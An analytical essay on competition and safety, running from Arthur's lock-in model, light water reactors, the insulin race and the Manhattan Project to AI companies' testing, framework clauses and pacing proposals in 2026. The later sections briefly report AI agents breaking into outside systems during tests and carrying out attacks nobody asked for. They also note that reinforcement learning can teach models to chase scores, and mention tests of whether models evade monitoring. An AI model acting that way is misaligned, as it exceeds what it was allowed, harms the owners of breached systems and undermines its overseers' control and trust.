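Windscale and Cutter are well known because they went wrong, and the Covid-19 vaccines partly because they went right, so we cannot tell from these three cases how often haste causes harm. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 hurried projects end in an accident, and 10 of every 1,000 unhurried ones. Haste would double the risk, but 98 percent of hurried projects would still end safely. Someone who studied only three of the accidents could not learn either fact. The data on drug-review deadlines at least include the drugs that caused no trouble.

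Even within one case, an accident rate can be misleading. The Windscale operators completed at least fifteen anneals before the one that caused the fire. This suggests a rough accident rate for annealing, though the danger probably grew as the intervals between anneals lengthened. But we can't use that rate to measure the effect of haste, because all of the anneals took place under the same pressure to keep producing material for bombs.

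## Three histories of early choices and early leads

Britain was tied to the Windscale piles because it had no alternative. A market can also become tied to an early choice, even when every buyer is free to choose something else. In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur showed how this happens when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Engineers improve the design with each machine they build, suppliers and training courses grow up around it, and its users can share parts or files.

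### How chance can settle a market

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose each buyer gets 5 units of value from the technology they prefer and 2.5 from the other, plus 1 unit for every earlier buyer of the technology they choose. The table shows eight buyers, four who prefer each technology.

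| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 2.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 3.5 | 5 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 6 | 3.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 7 | 3.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 8 | 3.5 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 6.5 | 6 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 7.5 | 6 | A | 5 |
| 8 | B | 8.5 | 6 | A | 6 |

Once A leads by three, everyone from then on buys A, even people who prefer B. A ends up with seven of the eight buyers. If the same people had arrived in the order B, A, B, B, B, A, A, A, seven of them would have bought B. An observer who knew everyone's tastes but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would win, but not which.

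With these numbers, each technology starts with an even chance of taking the market. A lead of one buyer raises A's chance to two-thirds, and a lead of two raises it to five-sixths. The market settles after nine buyers on average. If each earlier buyer adds only 0.2 units instead of 1, A needs a lead of 13 to take the market, which settles after 169 buyers on average. Chance still decides the winner, but there is much more time to intervene.

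Popularity can also make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Buyers then shift towards whichever of two competing technologies is behind, so early leads gained by chance even out and the two technologies share the market.

Under increasing returns, the worse technology can win. Arthur gives an example in which all buyers are alike and the first one gets 10 units from A and 4 from B. B improves faster with use and would overtake A after about 30 adoptions, but each buyer considers only what is available now. They all choose A, so B never improves.

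### Cheap changes and late knowledge

In the example with eight buyers, the sixth chose A by half a unit, so a slightly larger subsidy would have kept this buyer with B. After the eighth buyer, the subsidy would have to exceed 3.5 units, and each further sale of A adds another unit to that amount. Intervention is therefore cheapest early, when people know least about which technology they will regret.

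In the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described the same problem for harmful technologies, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, society can change a technology cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Chlorofluorocarbons are a good example, since manufacturers had used them for about 40 years before chemists warned that they could damage the ozone layer.

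Collingridge proposed relying less on forecasts and favouring choices that are easy to correct. In Arthur's model, that could mean paying to keep B in small-scale use until people know more about both technologies. The drawback is that some users have the less popular technology for a while, whether or not it turns out to be the better one.

Slower adoption also helps if people can learn about the harm from limited use. A trial can reveal a drug's common side effects before millions of patients depend on the drug. But damage to the ozone layer became measurable only after CFCs were used worldwide, so slower adoption would have delayed both the harm and the clearest evidence of it.

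### Whether markets get stuck with worse technologies

Economists widely accept that early choices persist. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis question whether people often get stuck with a bad choice that they could have avoided. Persistence may do no harm if the alternative was no better, as with which side of the road a country drives on. A choice can also turn out badly even though nobody could have known better at the time. To show that a market failed, a critic has to find an alternative whose benefits exceeded the cost of adopting it, and show that someone knew this or could have known it.

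They also argue that people can profit from preventing such failures. If B will eventually be more valuable than A, B's owner can sell to the first buyers at a loss and recover the money from later ones. The owner of A can offer discounts too, but has less to gain from winning the market. This can't happen in Arthur's basic model, where nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices.

Video recorders show that a large early lead can disappear. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. The rival VHS format used a bigger cassette that held more tape. In the summer of 1977, RCA launched a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, twice as long as Sony's newest model. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the two formats were nearly identical except for recording time, which buyers cared about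 a great deal, although people often cite this as a case in which the inferior format won.

Still, well-informed buyers can get stuck with the worse technology. Suppose the value of each technology depends on how many people eventually use it, and 100 buyers all know that B would be better than A for them as a group. Everyone choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, as Liebowitz and Margolis point out, but so is everyone choosing A, because a buyer who switches alone ends up with a technology that nobody else uses. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also finds that expectations about what others will buy can strengthen lock-in. The buyers need someone to coordinate them, and a technology's owner could do so if it has money to spend.

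Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report in *Path Dependence* that claims of harmful lock-in have no empirical support in private markets, and that less is known outside those markets. Governments and armed forces choose many dangerous technologies, often for reasons that have little to do with later civilian users. Nuclear power is therefore a better test of harmful lock-in than video recorders.

### Light water reactors

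Light water reactors use ordinary water both to cool the reactor and to slow neutrons. Their early rivals used heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen), graphite combined with a gas, or liquid sodium coolant. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water, which experts considered inferior, came to dominate the market largely because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines.

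The Navy wanted a compact engine that could run underwater without air. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose a light-water reactor before researchers had finished studying all the alternatives. The Navy launched the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, in January 1954. By the end of 1960, it had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. By then the main reactor suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had also built or begun eight civilian power reactors.

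The same people brought light water to civilian power stations. In December 1953 President Eisenhower called for peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the quickest way to build a power station was to adapt a naval reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear development, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. Rickover's team built the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in less than four years.

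The manufacturers then sold early plants at fixed prices and bore any unforeseen costs themselves, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a technology to do. For one plant announced in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the cost the AEC had quoted the year before. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear plants between 1962 and 1965.

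Exports added to light water's momentum. The American government subsidised reactors in Europe, but only types that had been tested in the United States, which helped Westinghouse and General Electric. When European buyers gave up their own gas-cooled designs for light water, American utilities took this as a sign that light water was good. The rush of American orders in turn encouraged the Europeans.

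Experience also lowered costs. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and that completing a second cut it by a further 4 percent. Suppose that, with no experience, a light water plant would cost 100 and a rival design would cost 90. After two light water plants, the next would cost about 84, so a utility comparing current costs would pick light water. But completing one plant of the rival design would lower the cost of the next to about 79. Lock-in based on this much learning is fairly weak, since one subsidised plant could reverse it.

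Belief in future improvements may have mattered more than operating experience. In 1968, the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed for 926. Buyers were relying on manufacturers' promises about much larger reactors, and no rival design had a sponsor that could make equally convincing promises.

### Whether a better reactor lost

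Cowan's main evidence that light water was inferior comes from operating records up to 1987. Heavy water reactors, which Canada developed, produced a larger share of their maximum output than light water reactors did. An advanced British gas-cooled design also performed very well from the mid-1980s.

The records don't establish which type of reactor is better. Cowan notes that they do not adjust for differences in regulation, and that when averages for each country are compared, light water looks much better, though still worse than heavy water. A reactor that runs more of the time may also cost more to build, and heavy water itself is expensive.

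There was also no clearly better choice in the 1950s. In a 1954 appraisal, a light water design had the lowest estimated cost of electricity, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses, came next at 0.65 cents, followed by another light water design at 0.68. A reactor with sodium coolant and graphite came last at 1.03 cents. According to the appraisal, even the gap between first and last might be within the margin of error. If light water did turn out to be worse, choosing it was mostly a mistake that nobody could have identified with confidence at the time.

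The Navy's choice was also less arbitrary than a chance run of buyers in Arthur's model. The Navy tried sodium cooling in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, and replaced that reactor with a light water one after a few years. Sodium reacts violently with water, a serious drawback in a submarine. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, adds that two sodium-cooled reactors on land partly melted, in 1955 and 1966.

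The American government later spent heavily on sodium cooling. From about 1968 Milton Shaw, who had led the Shippingport project and now ran reactor development at the AEC, put all of his division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder. The programme never built its planned prototype. It was slow and expensive, prospectors found more uranium, and people worried that breeders would spread material for weapons. This counts against the idea that sodium reactors were superior and needed only government support. It does not prove that sodium was a poor choice from the start, because by then light water had received more than a decade of additional development.

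Cowan therefore makes a strong case that the Navy's head start explains why light water won, but a weaker case that a better technology lost. Heavy water is the most serious candidate for that better technology. It had decades of support in Canada and sold in several other countries, so it kept some of the market.

The early lead may have done more harm by making people complacent. Naval reactors and Shippingport had run for about a decade without serious trouble, and officials could take this as proof that they had mastered safety. When Shaw turned to the breeder, the AEC cut back the national laboratories' safety research, including work on what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. Rofer, whose own reactor division at Los Alamos closed in the reorganisation, thinks continued research might have prevented the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

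That is possible but hard to establish. The main test engineers had planned was meant to simulate a broken pipe, but at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments, and at Fukushima a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems. It is easier to support the more general lesson that ten safe years with a few small reactors provided little evidence about the much larger ones utilities were ordering, and that those orders made the missing research more important.

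### The race to make human insulin

In the 1970s, people with diabetes depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Three teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria, while American safety rules made some methods much harder to use than others. The race is therefore a test of whether the timing of safety rules can affect who leads.

Rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, came unusually early. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments because they feared that altered bacteria could spread disease, though nobody had yet been harmed. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules for the scientists it funded. Work with human genes generally required the highest level of containment, in sealed laboratories of the kind used for deadly germs, and very few scientists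 had access to one. Work with DNA that chemists had built from scratch was much less restricted.

Teams at Harvard and at the University of California, San Francisco, used natural genes. They extracted the genetic message for insulin from pancreas cells, copied it into DNA and inserted the copy into bacteria. Because of the rules, they started with rat genes instead of human ones.

Genentech, founded in 1976, worked with chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles. Scientists already knew the sequence of insulin's 51 amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. The chemists worked out a stretch of DNA that would produce this sequence and built it themselves. They needed no human tissue and no sealed laboratory. The NIH rules also did not formally bind Genentech, because it was a private company. Similarly, today's federal policy on DNA screening binds only buyers with federal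 grants.

The rules slowed both university teams. Harvard lost about seven months because the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted from July 1976 to February 1977 all experiments that needed high containment. In early 1977 the San Francisco team used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier before announcing in May that it had copied the rat insulin gene.

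Genentech's partners practised on somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, and got bacteria to produce it in 1977. In late August 1978 they joined the two chains of human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech within days. The Harvard team had made bacteria produce rat insulin by that summer, but had to travel to a military laboratory in England to work with the human gene. After weeks of work there in September, the team discovered that rat DNA had contaminated its samples.

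The timing makes it plausible that the rules changed who won. The San Francisco team had copied the rat gene 15 months before Genentech's partners made human insulin. Without the rules, the university teams could have started on human tissue much sooner and used the same basic methods.

But besides copying the gene, the university scientists had to make bacteria produce the protein and then cut it into its finished form, whereas Genentech's method produced the two chains directly. Suitable human tissue was scarce, and contamination, not regulation, caused the failure in England. Genentech also had a single commercial goal, while the university scientists wanted to learn how the natural gene worked, which they could not do with synthetic DNA.

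Before the rules came out, two of the City of Hope scientists had already applied for a federal grant to make somatostatin with synthetic DNA, so the rules did not create the winning method. But they made the rival method, which used natural genes, harder to use just as the synthetic method was becoming practical. This probably widened Genentech's advantage, but every team using natural genes was subject to the rules, so we can't tell whether Genentech would have won without them.

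The advantage did not lock the industry into synthetic genes. The NIH relaxed its rules at the start of 1979, after experiments and further study suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. That year Genentech made human growth hormone, a protein with 191 amino acids, by combining natural and synthetic DNA, because building the whole gene would have taken too much work. When Lilly began selling human insulin in 1982, the Danish company Novo was introducing its own version, which it made by chemically altering pig insulin.

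The insulin case also suggests a way around the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators can impose strict rules while little is known and loosen them as evidence arrives, which is often easier than tightening rules on an established industry. But temporary rules can have lasting commercial effects. A regulator that treats two methods differently should be confident that their risks differ, since a company may gain a lead from the distinction before anyone can check whether it is justified.

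### The atomic bomb and the German rival

The insulin teams could follow much of their rivals' work in scientific journals, but the Americans who built the atomic bomb knew little about the German programme they were racing. German chemists had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and many of the physicists who urged the United States to build a bomb had fled the Nazis. By 1944 the American effort, the Manhattan Project, was using 0.4 percent of the country's output.

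By then Germany had given up on a large programme. In June 1942 its armaments chief, Albert Speer, and its nuclear physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of that year that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued research but never built an industry around it.

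The Americans still feared that Germany might have a usable bomb first. The nuclear analyst Makhijani describes an August 1943 report in which the committee overseeing the project warned that this could happen if the war dragged on. The Americans were ahead, but they hurried because they feared they were behind. The Germans, who were behind, felt no such pressure. Bernstein and Cassidy recount that captured German scientists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard the news from Hiroshima.

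In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but work at Los Alamos continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left before Christmas because his reason for joining no longer existed, but hardly anyone followed. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The United States was also still at war with Japan, and the government had already built enormous factories to make uranium and plutonium.

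In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use this history to argue that false beliefs about rivals can lead a country to rush to develop a dangerous technology. They also discuss the missile gap of the 1950s, when officials sidelined doubts from the American army and navy and kept the true number of Soviet missiles secret for years. Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct because fewer people can challenge the estimate.

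A decision based on a false belief can still be reasonable. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Even a one-in-ten chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic weapons could justify a very large effort. Their argument best supports finding out early what a rival is doing. Accurate intelligence in 1942 might have reduced or delayed the project. By late 1944, the project continued even after the mistake was discovered, because the factories existed and officials had other uses for the bomb.

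Talk of a race can also do harm even when no one is wrong about a rival. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) discusses the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including pressure to neglect safety and a greater risk of conflict. Some people also benefit from the narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a contest with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Their stake in the claim is a reason to check it, though it does not make the claim false.

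The American sprint helped start a real race. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Spies had supplied so much information that the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. As in Gan's model of leaders and followers, the follower caught up faster because the leader had already done much of the work.

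American intelligence made the opposite mistake this time, since the CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expects its lead to last longer than it does may put off agreements until its rival has caught up. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were in place. The American monopoly lasted four years, but it did not secure an agreement or keep other countries from building the bomb.

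## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies publish safety policies, test results and some of their disagreements while they are still competing, whereas historians could judge the managers of Windscale and the Manhattan Project only after governments released their papers. The companies' documents show fairly well what each company released and when. Motives are much harder to establish, because the explanations come from the companies, their rivals or staff who spoke anonymously.

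### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing. Later models were tested for much less time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

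In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the short testing time, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Both explanations could be true. A week of automated tests may cover more cases than a month of manual ones, but automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. To distinguish between the explanations, an outsider would need comparable records of the serious problems each round of testing missed.

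Companies have also released models without publishing a safety report at the same time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report does not show that a company skipped the tests, and Google said it had tested Gemini before release. But customers and outside researchers used these models without knowing what the tests had found.

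### What the frameworks allow when a rival goes ahead

The clearest evidence that competition affects precautions is in the companies' own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The revision lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

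In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. A revision in October 2024 added that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reported that the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises a delay if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

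Such clauses don't show that a company has done what they permit. OpenAI's version at least requires a public announcement, so outsiders should be able to tell if the company uses it.

The usual argument for these clauses is that one more careless developer adds little risk once a rival has created the danger. This argument is reasonable if the danger comes only from the most advanced system, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game. It is much weaker if each developer's systems add a separate danger, as in Gan's model, because a second careless company could then nearly double the risk.

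### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in its ability to find them.

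On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June. He thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

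A lead plausibly made the decision to withhold a model easier. A company that is several months ahead can wait four months without falling far behind, and Anthropic's policy ties delay to being ahead. But the company with the most capable model is also the first to have a dangerous model, so leaders would withhold more models than followers even if the size of their lead did not influence them.

Anthropic had other reasons for caution. It could have faced lawsuits if criminals had used the model, and large corporate customers may prefer a supplier that looks careful. It could also continue its research during those months, so holding back the release was a smaller sacrifice than stopping development would have been.

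OpenAI's conduct in September suggests that a company can hold back even without a comfortable lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes as its latest frontier model.

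By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI may have held back because of the danger, the bad publicity or the prospect of regulation, all of which were growing.

We can't determine the effect of a lead from a few episodes without a comparison group. The best available comparison would be with how long a follower holds back a model when it reaches the same capability. This comparison would be imperfect because the follower releases its model later, when organisations have had more time to repair their software, so a shorter wait might be reasonable and have nothing to do with competition.

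### Government tests and published safety work

Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing partnerships with the American government since 2024. The government later signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow it to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

In August 2026 leading companies accepted a further voluntary arrangement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not publish the rules, but it reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. The review can therefore delay a model's release but comes too late to slow its training. The company's own staff would have limited access to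 the model during the review, which could also slow research that depends on it.

Companies also now publish more about their internal work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI has published years of figures on its training progress. Outsiders can learn a lot from these reports, but their growing number is weak evidence that companies are becoming more careful, because companies also have more models and more failures to report. KTVU notes that Google disclosed some incidents only after a newspaper asked about them.

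### From July to September 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly. The companies would disclose almost everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The proposal would directly limit the speed of development, but it isn't binding unless governments adopt it.

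In a September essay, Amodei, whose company was itself at the frontier, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks nobody had asked for. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. This argument resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause and has the same weakness if institutions need many years to prepare.

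The essay sets out three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

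The first step could make a limit on speed enforceable, though it does not set one. According to The Indian Express, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, so they could notice an undisclosed training project much sooner than an outsider.

Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also accept such evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because companies use unreleased AI models to build the next ones.

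Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but this would not limit development.

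### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

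The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or standard testing method. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

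It will be hard to tell what difference the accord makes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators when they signed it, and OpenAI had halted its new model the day before. Someone who compared the companies' conduct in August and December could easily credit the accord with changes that began before it.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements of a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and capability limits that companies could pass only with better safeguards. Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that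 no particular incident prompted the decision. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions.

Outsiders cannot check the original schedule, but Anthropic probably did delay the work. Tech Trenches notes that the company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. Anthropic's motives are less certain, since it listed its shares on 19 November and a reputation for safety may appeal to investors. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

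Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend the wait.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly a company can build each generation. The table shows how many generations a company can build a year, assuming that it needs each generation to help build the next and that all other capability research stops during the wait.

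| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A wait between generations has a modest effect at first, but a large one if AI greatly speeds up its own development. This explains why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26.

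The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because companies can keep working with older models during the wait. They could also make each generation a larger step, which would make progress less gradual. Someone also has to decide which research counts as safety work, and under Anthropic's rule the company itself decides.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measurement

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. Their two principles were that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve.

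Pachocki's proposal would limit the speed of AI development only if safety work fell behind, and so far it binds nobody. It does not specify the first milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI reports its logarithm, also called loss, and lower values are better.

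The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. A limit on loss could therefore stop developers before they reach abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a limit based on known dangers could not do.

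On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss useful for research but inadequate as a limit by itself. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well, and this can greatly improve a model without changing its measured loss. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show this effect.

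| Model | Loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If that training rewards the wrong behaviour, a model may learn to aim for high scores instead of doing what people want.

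These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but OpenAI proposed something slightly different. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a wait before companies use new models internally. A mixture of measures is harder to manipulate, but it makes it easier to dispute whether a company has exceeded a limit. The choice of measures also matters commercially, because companies with different training methods would reach a given limit at different times.

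### What binds whom

By early December, the only restrictions on the speed of development were ones companies had imposed on themselves, though government review could delay a release.

| Proposal or step | Who has agreed to it | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of superintelligence to 2040 | Nobody | It would if governments adopted it |
| Voluntary government review | Participating companies | It can delay release by up to 30 days |
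| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
| White House Accord | Six companies, with no penalties | No |
| OpenAI's pause in September | OpenAI alone | Yes, temporarily |
| Training delay | Anthropic alone | Yes, by at least six weeks |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic alone | Slightly |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody, unless Congress acts | It would |
| Common capability limits | Nobody | They would if safety work fell behind |

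Amodei argues that one company's example can still spread, because when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may mention the practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators came soon after Anthropic's, which fits Amodei's account. But OpenAI said it had already been discussing pacing for weeks, and both companies were under public pressure. A limit on speed may also spread less easily than an audit, because a company that copies the limit gives up some of its chance to catch up.

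### Who would gain from pacing

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the rules would let incumbents shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. Nolan reports a similar fear among smaller laboratories about the government's unpublished review. Only a few large companies were present when officials discussed it, and customers may come to prefer models with government approval.

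The objection is stronger against some rules than others. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a small one. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier slows the leaders first and gives others time to catch up. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting models well behind the frontier and publishing the rules. A company that profits from a rule can still be right that the rule is needed.

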